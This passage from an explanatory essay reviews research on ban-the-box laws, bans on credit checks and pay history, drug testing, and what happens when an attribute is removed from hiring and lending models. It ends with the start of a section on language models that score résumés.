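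It is puzzling that a law hiding criminal records would harm Black people who have them. Agan and Starr found that Black applicants with records gained a few callbacks, and Rose found no drop in employment among nonwhite people with records in Seattle. One explanation Sherrard suggests is competition for jobs. If employers wary of criminal records start avoiding young Black men, some of those without records will apply instead to employers known to accept people with convictions. Their clean records give them an advantage there, so they may take jobs that people leaving prison would otherwise have got.

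Sherrard had no data on jobs, so competition for jobs is only a possible mechanism. The measure counts people who return to prison for violating the terms of their release or committing new crimes, but leaves out arrests and time in local jails. Still, the difference between the effects on Black and white people is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if competition for jobs is the wrong explanation, the finding is a reason to track results by race when a state adopts one of these laws.

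### Crime by people with and without records

If ban-the-box laws keep some people without records out of work, they could also lead to first offenses, which a study of released prisoners would miss. Sabia and colleagues studied arrests using monthly reports from local police agencies from 2004 to 2014. After a law took effect, property crimes that led to the arrest of a Hispanic man rose by about 10% to 12%, depending on the estimate. Violent crimes changed much less, as one would expect if people were stealing because they had lost income.

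They found no such rise for Black men, although Doleac and Hansen's estimates suggest that Black men lost more jobs. Sabia and colleagues point to public assistance as an explanation. After the laws took effect, Black men without much education became more likely to receive it, mainly as food stamps, while similar Hispanic men did not, perhaps because of language difficulties or fears about immigration status.

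That explanation is plausible, but it depends on job losses that the corrected ACS results don't show. The police data are also incomplete. In 2012 only 15 states reported all of their crime through the system, and just 69 counties with a new law contributed to the main estimate. The estimates for Hispanic men over 25 were only marginally significant under a stricter test designed for data from few states. Because the reports don't include prior arrests, they can't show how much of any increase came from people with records. Sabia and colleagues estimate that the laws caused about 70,000 extra property crimes, at a social cost of $401 million a year, but these figures are much less certain than they look.

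### Whether the evidence justifies abandoning the laws

Granik and Kulow argue that the evidence against these laws' effectiveness is inconclusive and doesn't justify abandoning them. They see the laws' weaknesses as reasons for further reform, including better enforcement and financial incentives for employers.

Most of the laws researchers have studied were weaker than California's Fair Chance Act, which took effect in 2018. Doleac and Hansen's data end in 2014 and Sherrard's in 2016, while Kaestner and Wang's include only the act's first two years. Kaestner and Wang suggest that they may have found no effect because enforcement was weak and many employers were already willing to hire people with records.

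But the evidence is too inconclusive to support the laws or to count against them. Rose's results make it unlikely that a law like Seattle's greatly increases employment among people with records, and Sherrard's make it unlikely that such laws greatly reduce returns to prison nationwide. A legislature that wants either result has little reason to expect it from a short delay in asking about records. Trying a stronger law would be reasonable if the state also collects the data to find out whether it works.

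The table summarizes the studies. Changes marked "points" are in percentage points.

| Study | Design | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Seattle compared with other parts of Washington State, using earnings and court records | People with records | No consistent change in employment |
| Weiss and colleagues | Each hiring stage at one large employer | Applicants with records | No improvement in offers or in passing the final check |
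| Jackson and Zhao | Massachusetts, people with a record compared with people who acquired one later | People with records | Employment down 2.4 points; slight fall in reoffending |
| Craigie | National survey with self-reported convictions | People with convictions | Public employment up about 30% |
| Shoag and Veuger | High-crime compared with low-crime neighborhoods | All residents | Employment up by as much as 4% in high-crime neighborhoods |
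| Doleac and Hansen | CPS, 2004–2014 | Men aged 25–34 without a degree | Employment down 3.4 points (Black men) and 2.3 points (Hispanic men) |
| Burton and Wasser | CPS and ACS with corrected laws | Minority men | CPS result similar; no detectable effect in ACS |
| Kaestner and Wang | CPS, 2004–2019 | Men without a degree | No systematic effect |
| D’Alessio and colleagues | Honolulu before and after the 1998 law | Felony defendants | 57% less likely to have a prior conviction |
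| Sherrard | Prison records from most states, 2000–2016 | People leaving prison | No overall change in returns within a year; up 1.34 points for Black people |
| Sabia and colleagues | Police reports, 2004–2014 | Men arrested, with or without records | Property crime up 10–12% for Hispanic men; no rise for Black men |

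## Hiding other facts, and revealing more instead

Some states and cities keep other facts about applicants from employers, such as their credit reports and past pay. Other policies give employers more information. Both kinds of policy help test whether ban-the-box laws are unusual or whether hiding a fact generally hurts some of the people it is meant to help.

### Bans on credit checks

A credit report lists someone's debts, missed payments and bankruptcies. Credit bureaus and screening companies market these reports to employers as evidence of an applicant's character and risk of fraud. *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* (Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison, 2021) cites a 2010 survey in which about 60% of employers checked the credit of at least some applicants. Critics reply that people often miss payments because of a layoff or a medical bill, and that this has little to do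 with how well they work. Washington State passed the first ban on employer credit checks in 2007, and Friedberg and colleagues count eleven states that limit them.

These bans on credit checks go further than most ban-the-box laws because they still apply after a conditional offer. An employer can't waste an interview on someone who later fails a credit check, so it has one less reason to guess which applicants have bad credit. It may still guess if it thinks people with bad credit make worse employees. The bans exempt many jobs, especially in finance and management. Demos, an advocacy group that opposes credit checks, found no successful legal action under any of the laws, but employers ran fewer checks after the bans took effect.

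The bans seem to have helped people with bad credit. Friedberg and colleagues used a national survey that tracked people's employment week by week and asked whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Among unemployed people who had failed to meet them, the job-finding rate rose by about 28% after a ban. They found work roughly seven weeks sooner, which was worth about $3,700 in earnings, and stayed in their new jobs longer. The gain appeared only among people whose last job was of a kind the ban covered, so a general improvement in the economy is a less likely explanation.

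The job-finding rate of other unemployed people hardly changed. But they outnumbered those in financial trouble by more than two to one, so a fall too small for the survey to detect could have cancelled out the gain. Total employment didn't rise significantly, and the bans may mostly have changed who got the jobs.

Ballance, Clifford and Shoag found signs of this in *No More Credit Score*. Employment rose by about 4% to 7% after a ban on employer credit checks in neighborhoods where the average credit score was below 620. In neighborhoods with averages between 630 and 650, employment fell relative to other places. They also examined 74 million online job ads and found that more jobs in low-score areas began to require a college degree or previous experience. Employers had apparently replaced the credit report with other requirements, which some people with decent credit couldn't meet.

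### Why Black job seekers lost

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans on employer credit checks lowered job-finding rates among Black job seekers by 3 percentage points. Black workers hired after a ban were also 4 points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. Many supporters had expected the bans to help Black Americans because they have lower credit scores on average.

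Bartik and Nelson argue that removing information hurts the group for whom it was most precise relative to the employer's other information. They estimate that the errors in other screening tools, such as interviews, have a standard deviation about 60% larger for Black applicants than for white ones. An employer that can no longer use credit reports must rely more on interviews, which are a worse guide to Black applicants' ability.

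Phelps's model of statistical discrimination shows how this works. Suppose skill averages 50 among both Black and white applicants, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A Black applicant and a white applicant both have an interview and a credit report that each point to a skill of 70. The errors in these measures have a standard deviation of 10, except in the Black applicant's interview, where it is 16.

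With both the interview and the credit report, the employer estimates the white applicant's skill at 63.3 and the Black applicant's at 61.6. With only the interview, the estimates fall to 60 and 55.6. An employer that hires anyone above 58 would hire both applicants before the ban and only the white applicant after it. The two groups have the same average skill and equally accurate credit reports, so the whole difference comes from the quality of the interview.

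The explanation also fits the rise in job losses, since an employer that chooses with poorer information will make more hires that don't work out. The explanation doesn't depend on credit reports being especially informative. Blattner and Nelson (2021) found in *How Costly is Noise?* that credit scores predict default less accurately for historically underserved groups, partly because their credit files contain less information. But even if a credit report is a poor guide to a Black applicant, it can still be a better one than the impression of a manager who misreads the applicant in a twenty-minute conversation.

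Ballance and colleagues also found harm to Black workers, using the American Community Survey. After a ban, unemployment among Black people of prime working age rose by 1 percentage point relative to the change among white people. Bartik and Nelson found harm using the Current Population Survey, though they measured a different outcome. Data from the two surveys give conflicting results on whether ban-the-box laws reduced Black employment, but both indicate that these bans harmed Black workers. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job seekers in states with bans to check the result directly.

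Credit check bans may also have led employers to advertise fewer jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, by Cortés, Glover and Tasci, compared vacancies in exempt and affected occupations. Friedberg and colleagues report that postings fell in the affected occupations relative to the exempt ones.

Hiding a single old fact has less effect than banning the whole report. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie and colleagues found that when credit bureaus removed old bankruptcies from people's reports, borrowing rose but employment and earnings didn't change. Sealing old criminal records has also had little effect on employment. In Sweden, however, removing pawnshop borrowers' default notices after three years raised employment, according to a 2018 study that Friedberg and colleagues cite.

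### Past pay and the applicants who volunteer it

Many states and cities forbid employers to ask what applicants earned in their last job. An employer that sets its offer a little above someone's old salary can carry one company's underpayment into the next job, which is a particular concern for women. But applicants can usually still volunteer their pay, which can undo much of the ban's effect.

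Suppose five equally experienced applicants earned $40,000, $45,000, $50,000, $55,000 and $60,000. If nobody mentions their pay, the employer assumes each of them earned the average, $50,000. The two highest earners would therefore benefit from revealing their pay. After they do, the average among the three silent applicants is $45,000, so the one who earned $50,000 has a reason to reveal it too. The average for the remaining two is then $42,500, so the one who earned $45,000 also speaks up. The last applicant says nothing, but the employer can work out that this person earned $40,000.

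Economists call this process unraveling, and if it runs to the end, the employer learns everyone's pay without asking an illegal question. In practice it seldom goes that far, because some people regard their pay as private and some high earners worry about seeming too expensive. The more people stay silent for such reasons, the less an employer can infer from silence. A law can also forbid employers to rely on pay that an applicant volunteers, but like other rules on use, that is hard to enforce.

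Applicants without criminal records could also volunteer that fact, since ban-the-box laws don't stop anyone from writing "no convictions" in a cover letter. But a person with a conviction could write it too, so it is much weaker proof than a pay slip is of a salary. A manager may also find it odd that an applicant brought up crime at all.

If applicants did have an easy way to prove a clean record early on, Black men without records could protect themselves from the harm a ban does them when managers guess who has a record. But people with records would then stand out for not offering proof, just as they once did by ticking the box, and would lose the protection the ban was meant to give them.

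### Drug tests

A drug test gives applicants a credible way to show an employer that they don't use drugs. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, found that testing increased Black employment, contrary to what many people had assumed. States changed their testing laws at different times, some to encourage testing and others to restrict it. Where states encouraged it, Black employment in the industries that test rose by 7% to 30%, and Black workers' relative wages there rose by 1.4% to 13%. Black men with few skills gained most.

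Wozniak suggests that employers had overestimated drug use among Black applicants, or at least held suspected use against them because they couldn't tell who used drugs, and that testing let applicants who didn't use drugs prove that they didn't. In an earlier version of the paper, she found signs that employers who didn't test hired white women in place of Black workers.

The overall employment rate of Black men didn't change, Wozniak told the news site Mic in *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*. They moved from worse jobs into better ones, since the companies that test tend to be larger and pay more. This is a substantial benefit, but a state shouldn't expect drug testing to put many more people to work.

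Drug tests probably helped Black applicants more than criminal checks would, because drug use seems to differ little by race, while conviction rates do differ. A manager who expects a racial difference in drug use won't find one in the test results. A criminal check can correct a manager's exaggerated idea of the difference in convictions, but some difference will remain.

Better information about applicants doesn't necessarily hurt a group whose members score worse on average. Finlay (2009), in *Effect of Employer Access to Criminal History Data*, describes a study of a retail chain that introduced a personality test. Black applicants scored lower on average, but the chain didn't hire relatively fewer of them. Managers seem to have already been rating Black applicants lower, so the test added useful information about each person without changing their view of the group.

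### Opening criminal records

If hiding criminal records makes employers guess who has one, then revealing records should help Black applicants without them. Holzer, Raphael and Stoll (2006) tested this with a survey of employers in four cities. Among employers unwilling to hire people with records, those that ran criminal checks were more likely to have hired a Black man. Bushway (2004), in *Labor Market Effects of Permitting Employer Access to Criminal History*, compared states and found smaller racial gaps in employment where records were easier to get.

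Neither comparison is very reliable. Finlay points out that employers decide whether to run checks based partly on who applies. A company with many Black applicants may hire more Black workers and also run more checks, without one causing the other.

Finlay studied a change that took place between 1997 and 2004, when sixteen states put the records of people released from their prisons online, where anyone could search them for free or with little trouble. Individual employers didn't control this change, and its timing seems to have depended mainly on when the states had the technology. Finlay compared young people in these states with those elsewhere, using a national survey that asks about criminal history. People with records did worse in the job market once the records were online. People who had no record but belonged to groups with high incarceration rates seemed to do slightly better,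 but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The result may be weak partly because the websites covered only people who had been in state prison, usually on sentences of a year or more, which leaves out most people with a felony conviction. An employer that found no match still couldn't rule out a conviction, so the search exposed people with prison records without fully clearing anyone else. The survey also covered only a few years, when many of the young people in it were still in school or training.

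In later work, Finlay (2014) found that Black people without records had better employment outcomes when records were open. But according to Agan and Starr, the net effect on young Black men appeared to be negative, which suggests that the losses of those with records outweighed the gains of those without.

If Finlay's estimate is right, putting criminal records online, as Strahilevitz proposed, could reduce Black employment. That is awkward for anyone who opposes ban-the-box laws on the grounds that they do the same. Both findings can be true because a ban-the-box law only delays the check, and employers can still reject people with records later.

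### What would persuade employers

Governments could also let employers see criminal records but make them less worried about what they see. Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2022), in *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, tested several ways to do this on a US staffing platform that fills short-term jobs in warehouses, hotels and similar businesses. A business posts a job and its requirements, and the first qualified worker to accept gets it. The platform had been turning away people who failed a criminal background check.

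In March and April 2020, the platform asked 1,095 hiring managers whether they would accept workers with criminal records for their jobs. It told them that their answers could affect who could take those jobs in future. The researchers randomly varied the terms offered, including how much of the worker's wage the platform would pay.

Without any incentive, 39% of businesses were willing, and the table shows how that share changed. All rows except the full wage subsidy use the 234 managers who weren't offered a subsidy.

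| What the platform offered | Businesses willing (%) | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39 | – |
| To pay the worker's whole wage | 54 | +15 |
| Insurance for theft or safety damages up to $5,000 | 51 | +12 |
| Only workers who had done one job on the platform satisfactorily | 50 | +11 |
| Only workers with no arrest or conviction in the past year | 60 | +21 |
| Only workers with no arrest or conviction in the past seven years | 80 | +41 |

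The last figure is the least certain because it comes from only about 80 managers. Across all the managers, including those offered a subsidy, a seven-year screen raised willingness by 28 points, which is still nearly twice the effect of free labor.

Wage subsidies had surprisingly little effect on hiring. Almost half of the businesses turned down workers who would have cost them nothing, so the wage can't have been their objection. The largest federal tax credit for hiring people with records covers 40% of wages, which by these estimates would persuade only about 6 in 100 businesses to hire them.

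Insurance was a more efficient way to address managers' worries. Insurance covering losses up to $5,000 had about the same effect as an 80% wage subsidy, and raising the limit to $5 million added little. This suggests managers were thinking more about petty theft than about rare disasters. But if managers valued the insurance this highly based only on expected losses, they would have to expect a $5,000 loss on about 1.9% of working days, or nearly five times a year from one full-time worker. Managers were probably either very cautious or badly mistaken about the risk.

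Managers underestimated how well people with records perform. Some people with records had completed a first job before their background check came back, and 87% of those jobs earned five stars, compared with 86% for everyone else. Managers' guesses were about 12 points too low on average. Telling them the true figure raised their willingness to hire people with records by around 6 points and cost almost nothing. The ratings cover only first jobs, though, so they are weak evidence of how people would do over several months.

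The problem with the job-history requirement is that somebody has to offer the first job. The 39% of businesses that were willing from the start could do that, and after a single good review, many of the others would be willing too. Screening by date helps people with older records but shuts out those with recent ones.

A federal program already offers employers $5,000 of insurance, but it covered only 1,068 people in the most recent year Cullen and colleagues report. Managers in the experiment responded strongly to the same amount, so it may be that few employers know about the program or want to deal with the paperwork. The staffing platform made its own version automatic and raised the limit to $1 million. By August 2021, the changes had opened more than 12,000 jobs to people with records.

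Only about 14% of the managers the platform contacted completed the experiment, and all of the jobs were temporary. A business that accepts someone for a day of packing may still refuse them a permanent position. The researchers also couldn't test ban-the-box laws alongside the other policies, so the results don't show that insurance works better than delaying questions about criminal records.

### When hiding a fact is likely to help

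Hiding a fact is safest when it has little to do with the work and employers have something better to judge by. Ballance and colleagues cite a well-known study of musicians by Goldin and Rouse (2000), in which concealing applicants' sex at auditions increased the hiring of women. A player's sex has no bearing on how well she plays, and the judges could still hear her, so they had no reason to guess at her ability.

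A manager hiring for a warehouse has no such audition. A recent theft conviction is somewhat informative about the risk of theft, and an interview is a poor substitute. If the conviction is hidden, the manager is likely to turn to whatever else is on the form. Employers turned partly to degrees and experience, which are legal criteria, after the credit bans, but they seem to have turned to race after the ban-the-box laws in New Jersey and New York City.

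In the model in *Ban The Box?*, hiding criminal records can hurt people who have them even when employers can use a very accurate test of qualifications instead. Hiding records helps these people if most applicants could readily become qualified, but hurts them if few could. Still, the credit-check studies suggest that legislators who hide a fact should ask what employers will use instead and how accurate it is for each group. For example, a manager might learn more about a Black applicant from a short paid trial than from an interview.

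The woman with the eight-year-old theft conviction would do well under several of these policies. A trial shift could show how carefully she packs phones, though not whether she would steal one. Insurance would cover that risk. A check limited to the past seven years would show the manager that she has stayed out of trouble that whole time, without revealing the theft.

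## Removing an attribute from a statistical model

Many employers and lenders now sort applicants partly with a statistical model, which turns facts about a person, called inputs, into a score. A developer trains the model on past applicants, using software that gives each input a weight so that the scores fit those applicants' actual outcomes as closely as possible. Input exclusion is the counterpart of hiding a criminal record from a manager. It means leaving the record out of the training data, out of the inputs used to score new applicants, or both.

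Training a model without criminal records prevents it from using them directly, but also changes the weights on its other inputs. Any remaining input correlated with criminal records takes on some of the weight the record would have had, even if that input has nothing to do with the job.

### Where the weight goes

Suppose the warehouse scores applicants by the rating a supervisor would probably give them after six months. An otherwise average applicant with no record scores 70, and a record lowers the score by 20 points. Equal numbers of applicants come from two areas. In the first, 25% have records, and in the second, 6% do. Where applicants live doesn't affect how well they work, so a model trained on both criminal record and area gives area a weight of zero.

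If the developer deletes the record and trains the model again, the area gets a new weight. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In a simple linear model, the formula is:

new weight on an input = its original weight + (weight on the missing attribute × change in that attribute associated with the input)

The area's original weight is zero, and the share of people with records is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19 higher in the first area than in the second. The new weight on living in the first area is therefore −20 × 0.19 = −3.8. Everyone there, including the 75% who have no record, now scores 3.8 points lower than an otherwise identical applicant from the second area.

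| Applicant | Score with the record included | Score with the record left out |
|---|---|---|
| First area, no record | 70 | 65 |
| First area, with a record | 50 | 65 |
| Second area, no record | 70 | 68.8 |
| Second area, with a record | 50 | 68.8 |

The average score in each area is the same as before, but the penalty for having a record is now shared by everyone in the area, including people without one. If the warehouse interviews everyone who scores above 67, the first model selects all the applicants without records. The second model selects everyone from the second area and nobody from the first area, much like a manager who can't see records and guesses from race.

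The area adds very little accuracy. If the developer removed it too, every applicant would score 66.9, and the typical error from not knowing who has a record would rise only from 7.0 points to 7.2. Training still gives the area a weight because doing so slightly improves the fit.

Removing the record from a model has less effect when the remaining inputs together predict it well. Real applications contain many inputs, and free text can reveal a great deal. Suppose the woman with the theft conviction has a gap in her work history, a high school equivalency certificate and a series of temporary jobs, and 80% of past applicants like her had records. A flexible model trained without the record would take about 16 points off her score instead of 20, so removing the record would hardly help her. An applicant whose details suggest only a 2% chance of a record would lose less than half a point.

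The 20-point penalty also depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. If the target is past managers' hiring decisions instead of supervisors' ratings, the penalty measures how much those managers disliked criminal records. Excluding the record then spreads that penalty across everyone who resembles the people they rejected.

### How a model differs from a manager

A company that keeps its files can prove that race was not among a model's inputs, whereas a manager who has met an applicant knows her race and can't prove that it played no part in the decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that such records could make discrimination by algorithms easier to prove than discrimination by people. An investigator can look up which data the developer used and what the model was supposed to predict, then change one fact about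 an applicant and run the model again to see whether the score changes.

These advantages depend on the law requiring companies to keep the training data and open it to inspection. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The only way to find out what a complicated model does is to run it, so reading the code isn't enough.

A model also doesn't dislike anyone. The managers in Agan and Starr's experiment reacted to race and almost ignored the equivalency certificate, which was a much better guide to who had a record. At the conviction rates Agan and Starr reported, and with a 20-point penalty for a record, a model trained on accurate results would take off about 5 points for the certificate and, even if race were an input, less than 1 point for race, considering each fact separately. But a model trained on those managers' callbacks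 would reproduce their mistake.

A manager has to think of a proxy before using it, but training a statistical model tests every input and, in flexible models, combinations of inputs that no person would notice. A developer who doesn't intend to discriminate can therefore produce a model that uses many proxies, and looking for bad intentions won't reveal them.

### Mortgage applications without race

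In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis 2022) argues that this kind of answer proves very little.

Gillis used real mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected to simulate a lender. The lender trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, with more than 40 facts about each, and then predicted the risk of default for 2,000 others. Although race was not an input, the model still rated a larger share of white applicants as low risk. In an earlier version of the simulation, which Gillis developed with Jann Spiess, removing race made little difference to the gaps between groups. Also removing the ten inputs most correlated with race narrowed the gaps but didn't close them.

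From the other inputs, Gillis could also predict some of the traits that lenders may not use, including marital status and, with high accuracy, whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median. Ordinary loan information predicted race better than ZIP codes did, so a rule against using ZIP codes would miss most of the problem.

The defaults in this exercise are simulated. Gillis estimated them from which applications the lenders had rejected, then adjusted them to match published default rates, so the gaps in predicted risk don't measure the gaps at any real lender. The predictions of age, marital status and race are more reliable because they come from the actual applications. But they show only that the inputs contain information about these attributes, which a model trained to predict default will use only as far as it improves that prediction.

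Gillis also considers a stricter rule that would limit lenders to a list of approved inputs. The list would probably consist of traditional inputs such as credit history. In 2010, about a fifth of American adults had no credit history or too little to get a score. Newer data can help these people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that one lender's model, which used nontraditional data, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged those it approved 16% less interest on average.

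Excluding race can even widen a racial gap, because the same fact can mean different things for different groups. In the earlier example of uneven drug enforcement, 13% of the Black applicants with clean records had used drugs, compared with 18% of the white ones. A model without race would estimate a 16% chance of drug use for everyone with a clean record, too high for the Black applicants and too low for the white ones. Adding race would correct this if the developer had accurate data on drug use. If the developer measured drug use by arrests, adding race would make Black applicants look worse.

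Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about college admissions. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students than those students deserve, only a model that includes race can adjust for the difference. In hiring, such an adjustment would treat applicants differently because of race, which Title VII generally forbids.

### Eighty thousand online loans

*A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect for race in 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision without using race or gender. The platform estimated each borrower's race from surname and address, and gender from first name.

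If a lender prices risk accurately, each group's loans should earn about the same profit. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, while those to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers and men therefore got favorable terms for their risk, and women got unfavorable ones.

Coots and colleagues considered other explanations for the gaps. The platform aimed for higher profits on riskier loans, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups, so this policy should have made their loans more profitable. Differences in how carefully people shop for loans didn't seem to explain the gaps either. The platform wouldn't share its risk model, so the researchers trained their own on the same inputs. Without race and gender, their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated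 how often women would. Adding both traits corrected the errors.

Researchers estimated that switching a lending platform to the corrected model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise Black borrowers' interest rates by 0.8 points. Women's approval rate would rise by 1.5 points. The platform couldn't legally make the switch because lending law forbids it to use race or gender.

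These results suggest that excluding an attribute can change a model's predictions. If the platform's inputs had revealed race completely, a well-trained model would have been accurate for every group without being given race. The remaining inputs evidently captured only part of the predictive information in race, so the model erred in Black borrowers' favor. Excluding gender similarly disadvantaged women, because including it would have lowered their predicted risk.

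Whether the error is unfair depends on why the groups differ. If Black borrowers default more often because they have less family wealth to fall back on, many people would say a lender shouldn't charge them more for it. Charging women for a risk they don't pose is harder to defend. The study covers one lender and relies on estimates of borrowers' race, and its test would miss a lender that turned away good Black applicants but gave fair terms to the rest.

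### Keeping the attribute in training

Training shifts the record's weight onto proxies only because the record is missing at that stage. The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011 to keep a sensitive attribute in the training data and neutralize it afterward. At the warehouse, this would work as follows:

1. The developer trains the model on both records and areas. The record gets its 20-point penalty and the area gets a weight of zero.
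2. Before scoring new applicants, the developer enters the same value for everyone's record, such as the average of 15.5%.
3. Every applicant loses 20 × 0.155 = 3.1 points, so they all score 66.9 wherever they live.

The warehouse needs to know which past employees had a record and how they performed, but not whether any new applicant has one. An employer that has always rejected people with records has no such data, and an employer may not be able to get records that a state has sealed.

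*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applies the method to race in models that predict whether defendants will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. The commonly used models already leave race out. Nearly all their inputs are correlated with race, so removing those too would leave almost nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie therefore train the model with race included and then give every defendant the same value for it. In their second method, they train the model only on white defendants and apply the resulting weights to everyone, so differences between races can't influence the weights.

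In data from New York City, models built with either method would detain substantially fewer Black defendants than common models would. Neither method removes every racial gap. If past missed court dates predict future ones among people of the same race, the model still gives them weight, so a group with more missed dates will still have higher average risk scores.

The legal objection is that the developer has used race to build the model. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) argues that the method is illegal under *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's firefighter exam. The paper adds that the method corrects scores only on average, while the law protects individuals. Yang and Dobbie reply that their methods respect equal protection because nobody's score depends on their own race.

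Yang and Dobbie seem to have the stronger argument. New Haven threw out the results after it knew who had passed, whereas a developer can choose the weights before anyone applies. But a court that objects to any use of race may not accept this distinction, and an employer would take a real risk by relying on it. The objection is much weaker for criminal records, which aren't a protected trait under Title VII.

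### Testing each input

Bartlett and colleagues would instead check each input and drop those that burden a protected group more than the employer's legitimate aim requires. They base their "input accountability test" on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, in which women challenged a prison's use of height to select guards. The prison had a legitimate interest in strength, but height penalized women more than differences in strength could justify.

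The test uses strength to predict each applicant's height, then checks whether the part of height that strength doesn't explain is correlated with sex. If women are shorter than men of the same strength, height fails the test and the employer must drop it. At the warehouse, an applicant's home area would probably fail a similar test for race if the two areas had different racial makeups, because where people live has no connection to how well they work.

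Bartlett and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 loans from a consumer lender in Eastern Europe. They took measuring credit risk as the legitimate aim and represented that risk with facts such as income, debts and past repayment. One input they tested, a type of marriage, predicted fewer defaults. Among people with similar finances, women were less likely to have this type of marriage, so using it penalized them beyond their credit risk.

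With so many loans, even a trivial difference between men and women would be statistically significant. The researchers therefore asked how often a randomly chosen woman would have a worse value for an input than a randomly chosen man, and ignored results within one percentage point of 50%.

Only 3 of 37 inputs failed, and dropping them reduced accuracy slightly. The full model had a 74.3% chance of ranking a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid, compared with 74.1% for the reduced model and 72.2% for a model using only the basic financial facts. The reduced model therefore kept almost 90% of the accuracy the extra inputs had added.

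The hardest part of the test is measuring the legitimate aim. A lender has data on income and debt, but few employers have a direct measure of reliability, and a poor measure can cause a good input to fail or a bad one to pass. The developer also needs to know or estimate the sex or race of the people in the data. Because the test examines inputs one at a time, several that pass may still form a proxy when combined.

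The test's legal basis is disparate-impact law, which requires employers to justify a practice as necessary. The test would be much weaker under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, which would require only a plausible connection to the job.

### Testing the results

Gillis proposes that regulators focus less on inputs and more on what the finished model does. A regulator would run every lender's model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers, whose race and sex it knows, and compare the prices they are offered. It could check whether similar borrowers get similar terms, and whether the gaps between groups are wider or narrower than under the lender's previous method. Because the borrowers are hypothetical, the regulator could do this before the lender offers anyone a loan.

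This requires access to the model and a realistic set of test cases, but the lender doesn't have to collect its customers' race. The profit test that Coots and colleagues used needs even less, since a regulator can calculate it from repayments and estimates of race and sex. An employer could similarly check whether people hired with the same score later get the same ratings. That comparison leaves out everyone the employer rejected, and supervisors' ratings may be biased too.

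Someone still has to decide which people count as similar. Two borrowers with the same income but different credit scores are similar only if the credit score is a poor measure for one of them. Gillis sets no threshold for illegal discrimination because people disagree about this. Testing a model's results is also open to the Justice Department's general objection to disparate-impact law, that companies worried about unequal results will start choosing people by race.

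### When exclusion still makes sense

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes when a regulator should ban an input if a company will then choose the most accurate model it can. It mentions ban-the-box as an example of restricting inputs. Here, accuracy means making few errors about each group, and fairness means making errors about both groups at similar rates. The "fairness-accuracy frontier" is the set of results for which no other model could reduce both groups' errors and the gap between them.

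They give an example in which a regulator who cares only about equal error rates would ban a report on job applicants. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups are suitable for the job. Without the report, the employer has to guess and is wrong about half of each group. With it, the employer makes no errors about the first group but is wrong about 40% of the second.

This kind of equality is unattractive because the ban increases errors for both groups. The regulator could do better by making the report less precise for the first group until the employer misjudges 40% of each group, but that requires treating people differently according to their group. Liang and colleagues prove that when a regulator can do so, banning any other input that would change some decisions is always a mistake. In hiring, Title VII prohibits such treatment when the groups are races, so a ban may be the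 best remaining choice for a regulator who puts equality first.

They also find that excluding group identity itself makes every regulator in their model worse off if and only if the other inputs are balanced. Inputs are balanced when the most accurate possible model for each group makes fewer errors about that group than about the other. In one set of hospital data, the inputs were skewed rather than balanced, since even the most accurate model for Black patients was wrong about 4.2% of them and 1.9% of white patients. A company's data may be balanced or skewed, and *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) provides a statistical method for estimating the frontier from data.

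The theory accounts only for errors, not for the idea that punishment should end with the sentence or for the harm to the public when every employer rejects the same people. Someone who accepts those reasons may want to exclude a criminal record even if scores become less accurate. The omitted-variable formula then helps show when exclusion will do little harm to other applicants. The shift onto a proxy is small if the record has little predictive weight or if the remaining inputs do little to predict who has one.

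Old convictions often meet the first condition. If a conviction from eight years ago lowers a supervisor's rating by 2 points instead of 20, and the two areas differ in old convictions as much as they did in records generally, people in the first area lose only 0.38 points when it is left out. Liang and colleagues also describe making an input less detailed, as an option between using it in full and banning it. In 1997, for example, administrators at Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee applicants' test scores as ranges instead of exact numbers. A seven-year lookback limit similarly makes a criminal record less detailed by dropping old convictions.

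Deleting recent convictions is riskier, because more of their effect on scores will shift to people who have none. If the warehouse has good data on past employees, it would do better to keep recent convictions in the training data and set that variable to the same value for every new applicant.

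## Language models that read whole applications

A language model can read an entire application, including the cover letter, and score it or choose whom to interview. A developer can keep criminal records out of a statistical model by deleting a column from the data. A résumé has no such column, and several unlabeled lines may together reveal that the applicant has a record.

The résumé of the man who injured a cyclist while driving drunk shows a warehouse job until 2023, then nothing until 2025 except a logistics course from a provider that teaches only in state prisons. Since then he has worked for a moving company known for hiring people who have just left prison. The word "conviction" appears nowhere on the résumé. An employer could delete the course, but the man would lose credit for it and the two-year gap would remain.

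It is easy to confuse three claims about what a model does with a résumé like his:

1. The model can infer that he has been in prison, so it would answer correctly if someone asked.
2. The model does infer this while scoring him for a job, when nobody has asked.
3. The inference changes his score.

A model might be able to infer that an applicant was in prison but never do so while scoring. The applicant's score might also fall without that inference, because the model penalizes every two-year gap.

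### What models can recover

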